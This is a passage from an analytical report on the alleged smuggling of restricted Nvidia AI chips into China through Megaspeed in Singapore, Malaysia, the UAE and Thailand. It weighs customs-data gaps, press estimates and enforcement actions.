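Suspicion that Megaspeed also moved chips into China rests largely on Bloomberg's comparison, published in late 2025, of the company's imports with the equipment at its sites. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to estimate that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including at least 136,000 GPUs. More than half were Blackwell chips, according to Thairath. But when Nvidia catalogued the sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs. That left 50,000 chips, or 37% of the total, unaccounted for.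 Epoch AI thinks most of them were Blackwells and estimates that together they were worth about $1.7 billion and had the computing power of 111,000 H100s.

Such a gap could have innocent explanations. Some chips could have been in transit or in storage. In 2024, a US official visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to New York Times reporting cited in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. Bloomberg's total may also count some servers twice, if they entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia.

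Other evidence weakens the innocent explanations. Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026 found rows of server racks without their GPUs. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the company's processors had crossed several borders into China over several weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). A company that still had all its chips would normally benefit from letting inspectors count them, though it might also want to protect its customers' privacy.

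Megaspeed is also linked to the fraud cases. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *تحقيقان يكشفان شبكة آسيوية لتمرير رقائق «إنفيديا» إلى الصين*, cited people familiar with the companies' activities as saying that Li Ming took part in Megaspeed's main decisions. The Journal also reported that some of Megaspeed's servers were used to move chips to Century Litong, a Shanghai company. If this is right, the two Singapore investigations concern overlapping groups of people, and adding their totals could count some chips twice.

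### The claim of 240,000 chips

In November 2026, the technology news site The Information made the much larger allegation that a network of companies around Megaspeed and Century Litong had moved at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion or more, into China since 2023. Reuters could not verify the report.

The widely quoted totals measure different things:

| Report | What it counts | Period | Amount |
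|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 – November 2025 | At least $4.6 billion; 136,000 chips |
| Financial Times | Imports by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, from one American server maker | December 2024 – December 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| The Information | Chips allegedly moved to China by the wider network | From 2023 | At least $7.5 billion; 240,000 chips |
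| Reuters | Internal approvals for orders, deposits, loans and data-centre agreements | 2024–2025 | $13.3 billion |

Summaries of The Information's report suggest that its $7.5 billion total may overstate the value of chips diverted to China. According to Mint, the total includes $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed and another $2 billion routed through Speedmatrix. But the Financial Times attributes $4.6 billion of imports to Speedmatrix alone, so the two amounts may overlap. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* describes the $7.5 billion as the value of GPUs the network acquired, some of which may not have been sent to China.

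The total also conflicts with Nvidia's inspections. If the 240,000 chips include all 136,000 that Bloomberg counted, and about 86,000 of those were in Megaspeed's data centres, no more than

240,000 − 86,000 = 154,000

could have gone to China, unless someone moved the chips after Nvidia had catalogued them. The types of chip don't match well either. The Information describes H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas more than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwells. The Information may have found a large flow of older chips that Bloomberg missed, much of it through Century Litong's other suppliers. But then the 50,000 missing Blackwells would be a separate matter, and neither report would confirm the other.

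### What the companies and governments say

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that an American law firm will count all of its GPUs. A credible count that lists serial numbers and locations would be the best available test of the 50,000 figure.

In November 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. Senators read that statement back to him a year later (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He now accepts that smugglers have taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but says Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed and is still investigating.

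The US Commerce Department opened its own investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them US goods and will probably not get one. BIS cited a risk of diversion, which takes much less evidence to establish than a crime. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips.

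Nvidia's refusal to sell may not have stopped deliveries immediately. The Financial Times' import data run to December 2025, six months after the ban, and the supplier was Aivres, a server maker, rather than Nvidia. Nvidia says it rejects any sale in which a server maker names Megaspeed as the buyer, but this check works only if the server maker names the buyer correctly.

Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over possible false declarations. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, all of whom have been outside Singapore since the investigation began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says his government is working on a way for the United States to do its own enforcement, but Singapore, he says, lacks full information about where the chips ended up (The Straits Times' *S’pore working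 with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation. Three days later, the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking whether any of the chips had left the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

### The rack in Shanghai

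The best evidence that a particular restricted machine was in China comes from a bank loan. Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan and offered as collateral a GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said such machines were too big to smuggle. The loan documents gave the rack's serial number and placed it at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack (The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*).

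Gigabyte then checked its records and confirmed that it had shipped the machine to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (Business Standard's *Gigabyte traces Nvidia AI servers found in China to Malaysian customer*). These records and the Chinese loan documents cover the start and end of the machine's journey, so they are unusually good evidence that a restricted machine went from Malaysia to China, though its route between the two countries is unknown.

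The rack is weaker evidence about Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site. Gigabyte said its customer was not among the seven companies on the new US blacklist, according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026). The buyer could still have been acting for someone else, but for now the rack is stronger evidence of a route through Malaysia than of one through Singapore.

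Other equipment at the same data centre has a clearer connection. In May 2025, an $11 million shipment flew from Malaysia to Shanghai for Shanghai Kezhan, a company in which Megaspeed's former parent, 7Road, had acquired a 16.7% stake. The customs form described the goods as storage chassis but listed them under 8471.50, the code for computer processing units. Each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a storage chassis but about right for an eight-chip Hopper server. If they were servers, the shipment held about 42 of them, with perhaps 330 chips.

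Reuters also found records in a credit registry run by China's central bank showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had raised money against up to 764 AI servers and modules in China, worth $270 million (HeadTopics, *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, 2026). The registry does not show whether the machines contained restricted chips or how they entered the country. If each held eight chips, they would account for about 6,100, or only 2.5% of the 240,000 that The Information alleges. The true number in China could be much higher, because owners do not borrow against everything they have.

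### Dividing up the Singapore figure

Nvidia billed roughly $23 billion to Singapore in the year to January 2025, but less than 6% of that was for products delivered there. Many of the other deliveries went to Western countries, according to Nvidia. Chinese companies' share could have been a third or more, but some of it was probably for legal H20 chips. The public accounts don't show how much of the rest of that share was for offshore rental and how much was for diversion.

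The known diversion cases do little to explain Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue, because most of the servers involved would not be counted in it. Aperia allegedly bought from Dell, Supermicro and Asus, and Megaspeed's Malaysian arm bought from Aivres. Nvidia records its chip sales to server makers under the server makers' billing addresses. Singapore's share could therefore have stayed at 9% despite these cases, or risen to 22% without any diversion.

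About 63% of the Megaspeed chips in Bloomberg's count were in data centres outside China when Nvidia catalogued them, presumably for rental, and up to 37% may have gone to China. The fraud cases might add around 10,000 chips. Redirection was therefore probably substantial, with tens of thousands of chips possibly smuggled and even more available for Chinese customers to rent.

Prices suggest that China remained short of chips despite the smuggling. The Financial Times' sources said smuggled processors sold for several times their normal price, while Epoch AI puts the usual markup at 1.5 to 2 times. Even at the lower estimate, buyers in China would be unlikely to pay that much if diversion had replaced the supply that the controls removed.

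## How much of Malaysia's chip trade went on to China?

Between an eighth and a quarter of the computers Taiwan sent to Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 may have gone on to China. This estimate assumes that servers with restricted chips made up most of a gap of about $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian customs records. The gap is the best statistical evidence of a route through Malaysia, but some of it could come from differences in how the two countries classify goods and record their origin. The rest of the computers probably stayed in Malaysia, which had the data centres to run them.

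### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Taiwan exported $3.4 million of computers to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Exports jumped in December 2023, just after the second US rule took effect.

The starting figure exaggerates the 550-fold rise in two years. A second series, in Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, shows a 3,400% rise from March 2023 to $1.96 billion in March 2025, which implies 35-fold growth from about $56 million. The second series is labelled as GPU imports, but it probably covers much the same broad customs headings as the first, because its March 2025 total is close to the first series' $1.93 billion for computers and computer parts combined.

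| Month | Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, second series ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.12 |
| February 2025 | 0.63 |
| March 2025 | 1.96 |
| April 2025 | 2.74 |
| **Total** | **6.45** |

Imports in these four months exceeded those for all of 2024. Laptops fall under the same heading, but they can't explain growth this large. The researcher Lennart Heim also saw a pattern consistent with AI chips under trade code 8471.80, which includes Nvidia's baseboards.

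Heim suggested that the surge may have come from buyers hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline, or from companies processing the goods in Malaysia before sending them elsewhere. If buyers were rushing, January to April would be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

The worldwide AI boom must also explain some of the growth, though Malaysia's purchases were large even by that standard. In January 2025, Taiwan recorded $3.7 billion of exports to the United States under the three computer codes. Malaysia, whose economy is about one-seventieth the size of the US economy, bought nearly a third as much on a somewhat broader measure. Malaysian companies alone could hardly have needed that much computing power, so most of the final users were probably foreign. They could have used the servers without moving them out of Malaysia.

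### Could Malaysia's data centres absorb the hardware?

The power available in data centres limits how many AI servers a country can run. An eight-chip H100 server costs about $270,000 and draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load. A billion dollars buys about 3,700 of them, which need

3,700 × 10 kilowatts = 37 megawatts.

The newer Blackwell racks need almost the same power per dollar. Each costs $3.5 million and uses around 130 kilowatts, so a billion dollars' worth needs about 37 megawatts.

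Taiwan's exports to Malaysia from January 2024 to April 2025 were worth less than $12.9 billion. If they had all been AI servers, the servers would have needed at most 480 megawatts of power. Malaysia had about 1,300 megawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025 and another 3,000 under development, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). The servers would have used 37% of the existing capacity, or nearly half if the 1,300 megawatts include power for cooling.

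Malaysia's digital ministry says 16 of 27 new data centres are in Johor, the state next to Singapore, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). If Johor had the same share of national capacity, it would have had about 770 megawatts in mid-2025, still more than enough to power everything Taiwan had sent to the whole country.

Investment in Johor was also large enough to account for the imports. Nvidia, Microsoft, ByteDance and other companies invested more than $25 billion there in the 18 months to March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. That is about twice the value of the Taiwanese exports, though it presumably includes land and buildings. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports that DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, expects ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to reach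 960 megawatts of planned capacity in two Johor cities by 2027.

Malaysia could therefore have used the hardware it imported. But this test would miss even a large diversion. The gap in the customs records is $3.2 billion, and servers worth that much need only about 120 megawatts, less than a tenth of Malaysia's capacity, so their absence would not be noticeable in national figures.

The speed of the imports is harder to explain. The servers that arrived between January and April 2025 would have needed about 240 megawatts. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* put national capacity at 1,400 megawatts in November 2026, only 100 more than The Diplomat's figure seventeen months earlier. If both figures count the same thing, the extra 100 megawatts could power only $2.7 billion of servers.

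The figures probably don't measure quite the same thing. Operators could also have installed servers in data centres that were finished but empty, and some equipment may have waited in storage, as it did at one of Megaspeed's sites in 2024. The mismatch is a reason to check individual data centres, but it is weak evidence that servers left the country.

### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

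Comparing the two countries' trade records is a more direct test. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is $3.2 billion, or 84% of the Chinese figure.

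The Chinese figure is probably more reliable. Companies that import restricted Nvidia servers into China may be involved in a breach of US law, but they break no Chinese law by importing them. Epoch AI notes that selling such chips within China is also legal. Importers therefore have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, and they need proper customs papers to reclaim value-added tax on the purchase.

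An exporter in Malaysia had more to fear from filling in the form honestly, because US investigators or the server's maker might see it. From July 2025, the form could also show that the exporter had broken Malaysia's own rules.

This argument is weaker at both ends of the period. Before July 2025, Malaysia did not require a permit for these exports, so exporters had less reason to lie to Malaysian officials. Later in 2025, Beijing discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips, which gave Chinese importers a reason to be vague.

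However, a shipment with a vague declaration can still be counted in the right total. For example, the May 2025 shipment of "storage chassis" to Shanghai Kezhan still counted as computer processing units.

If freight and insurance added 5% to the value of a server in China's figures, they would explain less than $0.2 billion of the gap. Even a full month's trade in transit at the end of 2025 would explain only about $160 million, the monthly average of China's recorded imports. Servers usually travel by air, so the actual amount was probably smaller.

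**Classification** could explain much more. In July 2025, it probably accounted for most of the gap between Taiwanese and American figures for servers. Malaysian exporters might likewise have declared goods as parts that Chinese importers declared as servers. The best check is to compare the two countries' totals across all three computer codes. If Malaysia's exports of computer parts to China were more than $3 billion higher than China's recorded imports of parts from Malaysia, classification could explain the gap without any missing servers.

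Smugglers can create the same pattern by mislabeling goods. Malaysian officials say the sender of the servers they seized in June 2026 had declared them as computer components. If earlier shipments got through with that description, Malaysia would have counted them as exports of parts and China as imports of servers. A match across the three codes would therefore show that the goods were not missing from the statistics, but not that the trade was legal.

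Recording imports by country of **origin** is the other explanation that could account for most of the gap. If a trader in Hong Kong resold a Malaysian-made server to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, but China might record an import from Malaysia.

This could explain the Malaysian gap only if about $3.2 billion of Malaysian-made servers reached China through places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Malaysia's export figures for those places could confirm or rule that out. If China's figures instead list the country of consignment, this explains little of the gap.

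The servers may also have just been transferred between planes in Malaysia. Malaysian statistics would then usually leave them out, even if everyone had filled in the forms correctly, while Chinese officials might still list Malaysia as the country of consignment. In that case, the Malaysian exporters would not have misreported the shipments, but any servers containing restricted chips would still have reached China in breach of US rules.

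Some of the $3.8 billion was surely legal trade, since it includes ordinary servers and, until April 2025, could include servers with H20s. But legal sales don't easily explain the gap, because a company selling ordinary servers has no obvious reason to keep them out of Malaysia's export figures.

Freight and timing together might reduce the gap to about $2.8 billion. Classification and origin could reduce it much further, but only if both skewed the figures heavily in the same direction for two years. It seems more likely than not that restricted servers make up a large part of the remaining gap.

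### From dollars to a share of the trade

If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of H100 servers at $270,000 each, it would amount to about 11,900 servers with 95,000 chips. If it consisted of servers with eight Blackwell B200s at roughly $355,000 each, it would amount to 72,000 chips, with the computing power of about 166,000 H100s. Importers might also have declared the inflated prices that smuggled servers fetch in China. If those were double the normal price, the H100 estimate would fall to about 47,000 chips.

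The share of the trade is harder to estimate. The gap is about 25% of $12.9 billion, the most that Taiwan could have exported to Malaysia by April 2025. But the gap covers eight more months than that total. If Taiwan's exports had continued at their January–April pace for the rest of 2025, the two-year total would have been about $26 billion, and the share 12%. Including servers that came from the United States would reduce the share further.

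On the other hand, the gap doesn't include chips that are declared as tea at the Chinese border. On China's side, it also doesn't include chips that stop in Hong Kong and enter the mainland undeclared.

Shippers rarely describe such goods openly in shipment records. C4ADS (2026) searched for records of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. The average was $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server. The total equals 0.4% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures, even though it covers three transit countries and a longer period.

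### Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra

A New York Times investigation, carried by The Indian Express, identifies companies behind part of the trade. It concerns Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, which is majority-owned by the Chinese province of Shandong. The United States put Inspur Group on its Entity List in March 2023.

The Entity List applies to specific company names and addresses. Within days of being listed, Inspur registered its main business at a building down the road. American companies such as Intel had been selling to an Inspur subsidiary that the listing did not cover. Two years later, the Trump administration added some of Inspur's subsidiaries but left out Aivres, its Californian subsidiary. Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Aivres works with the same servers, employees and offices as its parent.

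Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The customers included data centres that serve Alibaba and ByteDance. One of them, according to DigiTimes, was Aolani, which rents computing power to ByteDance. This is good evidence that Chinese companies could use restricted chips abroad, but it doesn't show that the chips went to China.

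Taiwan's export figures would not include servers that Aivres shipped from the United States. But the $5.6 billion overlaps with the sums in the Megaspeed case, because Megaspeed was one of Aivres's customers. Bloomberg put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at no less than $4.6 billion, and Epoch AI names Aivres and Nvidia as the likely suppliers. Adding the two totals could count much of the hardware twice.

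The evidence that servers went on to China concerns a different company, Inspur. Its subsidiaries sent technology to an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia, which then shipped servers to Maginfra, a government-owned company founded in China in 2025. Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months.

The trade records give unit prices but don't describe the servers or their chips. More than 1,500 machines had prices consistent with high-end AI servers. If each held eight chips, they contained at least 12,000 chips. An ordinary server with a very large memory can also be expensive, so price alone can't identify the chips. The buyers make it more likely that these were AI servers, since Maginfra has supplied high-performance computers to Chinese universities and state-owned companies. In November 2025, it agreed to sell $165 million of such equipment to a division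 of a state-owned bank.

Maginfra has no direct formal link to Inspur, but its registered office is down the street from Inspur's headquarters. Many of its patents name inventors who have worked for Inspur, and the legal representative of its parent company has held posts at companies connected with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners. The office seemed deserted when a reporter visited. William George of ImportGenius, which analysed the shipment records, concluded that this was a state-sponsored network for evading export controls.

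American officials approved a licence in 2026 for Maginfra to buy H200s, so they do not seem to have reached the same conclusion. That licence can't easily explain the Malaysian servers, because the January 2026 policy covers only exports from the United States. If the servers did contain restricted chips, they were probably smuggled.

The size of Maginfra's imports also fits the customs gap. They came to about $117 million a month, nearly three-quarters of the monthly average of imports China recorded from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The periods may not coincide, and Maginfra did not exist in 2024, but a few companies of this size would be enough to account for China's figure.

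### Malaysia's permit rule

For most of this time, Malaysia had no export rule aimed at American AI chips. The Diplomat pointed out in June 2025 that Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 did not list servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, so a company could send one to China without breaching the act, even if the shipment broke US law.

The United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that entered the country. Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, told the Financial Times that the US government wanted to be sure servers reached the right data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship", as Fortune (2025) reported in March. Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister, and in July the government began requiring permits to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or ship them through Malaysia.

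Malaysia still requires no licence to import the chips, and data centres don't have to reveal who uses them. This weakens the permit rule, because officials have no complete list of the chips in the country and can't easily tell which have left. In November 2026, the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

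According to the same article, the government admits that it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports of chips. This seems to conflict with the permit rule, but officials may mean that Malaysia has no law written for this purpose and relies on the general powers of the Strategic Trade Act.

Customs officers have used the permit rule. The 72 servers they stopped at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 would have needed a permit under the act to be sent onward, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. On 15 October, officers seized another 30 servers there, worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The sender had declared them as electrical components.

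The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, more than twice as much as those in June, so they may have held newer chips. Officials have not named the chips or the destination. China is a plausible destination in both cases, but public evidence doesn't confirm it.

Customs officials link both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total value of the seizures at more than $25 million. The two known shipments account for almost exactly that amount, so the other three attempts can have added very little.

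If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggling, an average of about $4.4 million worth of servers a day went to China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The two seizures would equal less than six days of that trade. They show that officials are enforcing the rule, but they are far too small to have closed the route.

### Did the trade change after July 2025?

Juniewicz's totals can't settle this question, because about 18 of the 24 months they cover came before the permit rule. A useful test would compare China's monthly server imports from Malaysia before and after July 2025. Malaysia's export figures would be a poor substitute, because a fall in recorded exports could mean that companies had stopped sending servers to China or that they had started declaring them as something else. False declarations would widen the gap between the two countries' figures even if the trade had not changed.

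Individual cases show that some servers still reached China. Gigabyte delivered the rack that later turned up in Shanghai to its Malaysian customer in late 2025, months after the permit rule began. The company says it sent the rack as a sample, obtained every export permit it needed and had an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. It then made smaller deliveries to the same customer. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplies if it confirms a breach.

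Maginfra's imports probably continued after July 2025, since the company was founded only that year. But without the exact months, we can't tell from them whether the trade rose or fell.

In October 2026, the Chinese reseller Runli advertised 80 Nvidia B300 servers that it said were in Malaysia. It offered to send them through Hong Kong to Russia, or to any other country by arrangement. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that the data company WireScreen, which found the advertisement, could not confirm that any Runli shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. The advertisement shows that Runli was willing to offer this route, but the servers may not have existed.

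Prices suggest that smuggling had not met Chinese demand. Reuters reported in April 2026 that a server with eight B300s cost around $1 million on China's grey market, according to TechRadar. That is about two and a half times the value Malaysian officials put on each server they seized in October. The comparison is rough because the seized servers may have held cheaper chips. Still, a large premium would be consistent with the controls both reducing China's supply and redirecting some of it through Malaysia.

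The US rule of November 2026 may have a clearer effect on the trade than Malaysia's permit rule. Since the US rule took effect, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If the pause lasts, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia should fall sharply from December. China's imports from Malaysia should then also fall if they depend on new deliveries, but could stay steady for several months if traders already have servers in Malaysian warehouses.

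## What is known about the UAE and other routes?

There is much less evidence that restricted chips physically went to China from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) than from Malaysia. No published court case, seizure or customs comparison shows such a shipment from the UAE. The largest known case outside Singapore and Malaysia concerns a company in Thailand that allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Smaller numbers of chips went through Vietnam, India, Taiwan and Indonesia. Smugglers were using several of these routes before Singapore and Malaysia began to act against diversion.

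### What the UAE imported

Since October 2023, most sellers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. The requirement applied because the UAE was in a group of countries that BIS had drawn up over missile technology, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It did not come from a finding that Emirati companies had smuggled chips. Licence applications could take months, even for American companies such as Microsoft that planned data centres there.

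Public trade figures are a poor guide to how much AI hardware the UAE bought. TradeInt's *Uae Import Data for Computer Processing Units Under HS Code 847150* lists $1.19 billion of imports under the main server code in 2021, before the controls began. It names a pharmacy among the importers, so the code evidently covers many ordinary computers. For later years, CEIC's *United Arab Emirates Imports* gives a total for all information and communications goods, which fell from $62.6 billion in 2023 to $60.6 billion in 2024. An extra billion dollars of AI servers would hardly change a total that size.

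American export figures are not much better. The United States sold the UAE $31.4 billion of goods in 2025, according to The National (2026), or about $2.6 billion a month. The monthly average fell to $2.2 billion from May to September 2026, based on FRED's *U.S. Exports of Goods by F.A.S. Basis to United Arab Emirates*, although large chip deliveries had begun by then. The drop doesn't mean that few chips arrived, because the war with Iran may have reduced other trade and Nvidia's servers often travel directly from Asia.

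### The 2025 agreement and the first deliveries

In May 2025, the US and the UAE agreed on a framework for much larger chip sales. It would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Abu Dhabi company G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

BIS granted licences more slowly than that figure suggests. It first approved exports worth billions of dollars, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. In November 2025, it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, according to ServerNews. That was about a third of G42's yearly share under the framework. The hardware would cost about $1.7 billion, at $3.5 million per 72-chip rack, and need around 63 megawatts of power.

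The UAE's ambassador to Washington announced in May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived, but did not give the number, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. By then G42 had nearly finished the first 200 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises*. That capacity is enough to run all the chips in the November licence, even after allowing for cooling. G42 could therefore use at home all the chips it had permission to import, unlike some buyers in the smuggling cases.

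On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the licence requirement for the UAE government and a list of approved companies. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Other Emirati companies still need a licence. The November 2026 rule keeps an exception for approved buyers.

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its help in the war with Iran, and partly by the country's commitment to preventing diversion. Because the decision was made largely for diplomatic reasons, it is weak evidence about diversion and doesn't show whether inspectors had checked where earlier chips were.

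### Worries about G42 and China

G42's main critics in Washington have worried about its relationships rather than about particular missing servers. ServerNews reports that the company once had close ties with Chinese technology firms but broke with them as it sought American chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that previous US administrations feared technology such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips could leak to China through the UAE.

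An Emirati company could give a Chinese partner remote access or technical knowledge without smuggling any chips out of Abu Dhabi. Evidence of G42's past ties to China is therefore relevant to these risks as well as to smuggling, but it does not show that any of them happened.

G42 also has strong reasons not to send chips on to China. If it sold a few thousand there, it could lose access to hundreds of thousands. Its licence-free status ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, according to the law firm Steptoe. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times.

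That argument is much weaker for small traders. A trading company with no data centre and no American partners has far less to lose than G42, and small intermediaries appear repeatedly in smuggling cases elsewhere. BIS describes the UAE as a global logistics hub and keeps an export control officer there to watch for diversion.

### Did chips go from the UAE to China?

Epoch AI lists a dozen cases of alleged diversion up to the end of 2025, and no Emirati company is named in any of them. This is only modest evidence against a route through the UAE, since investigators may have looked harder at South-East Asia. The first batch of chips under the 2025 agreement arrived only in 2026, which also makes a large flow before then less likely.

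Customs figures give a rough upper limit on China's recorded computer imports from the UAE. Computers were not among the ten products China imported most from the UAE in 2024, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. The tenth, gold, was worth $330 million, so recorded computer imports must have been worth less. By comparison, China recorded an average of $1.9 billion a year in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

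The UAE's own export records give another limit on how many chips it could have sent to China. It exported $476 million of machinery to China in 2024, according to Trading Economics' *United Arab Emirates Exports to China*, in a category that covers computers as well as boilers and engines. If all of it had been eight-chip H100 servers at $270,000 each, that would be about 1,760 servers, or 14,000 chips. Machinery exports to Hong Kong were $378 million in 2023, according to Trading Economics' *United Arab Emirates Exports to Hong Kong*. Chips shipped outside servers would be recorded as electrical equipment, but the available evidence from other countries mostly concerns servers.

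Neither limit is reliable. In 2024 the UAE recorded only $0.4 billion of fuel exports to China, while China recorded $22 billion of Emirati crude oil alone. Records that omit that much fuel could also omit a few hundred million dollars of servers. And if China records imports by country of origin, its figures for the UAE leave out any Taiwanese servers that Dubai traders resold.

The evidence suggests little or no redirection of chips through the UAE on the scale of the Malaysian route, but it can't rule out a smaller trade. The licence process delayed the UAE's own purchases, but that does not mean China had fewer chips as a result.

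### Thailand and the Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men with secretly diverting billions of dollars' worth of the company's servers to China. The indictment describes purchases in 2024 and 2025 through an unnamed South-East Asian company, according to Fortune (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the unnamed company was OBON, a Bangkok firm at the centre of Thailand's national AI effort, and that Alibaba was one of several final customers (*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026).

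Prosecutors had charged neither company at the time of that report, as The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) points out. Alibaba denies any involvement, according to Thairath's *Bloomberg Reveals U.S. Suspects Thailand as Transit Point* (2026).

If the allegations are right, this one buyer's trade was almost as large as the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips, assuming half were B200s. But the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025. At $270,000 to $355,000 each, these would be roughly 1,400 to 1,900 servers, containing 11,000 to 15,000 chips in total.

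Prosecutors also say the buyer could not store or use so many servers and that brokers diverted most of them to China. "Most" implies at least $1.25 billion worth, but the figure could be much higher.

It is also unclear how many servers were ever in Thailand. A Bangkok company can order machines for delivery elsewhere, just as many of Nvidia's customers did through Singapore offices. Any servers that passed through Malaysia might appear in both the Thai case and the Malaysian customs gap, so adding the two could count them twice. Comparing Thai and Chinese server records, as Juniewicz did for Malaysia, would help to separate the two.

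### Vietnam, India and Hong Kong

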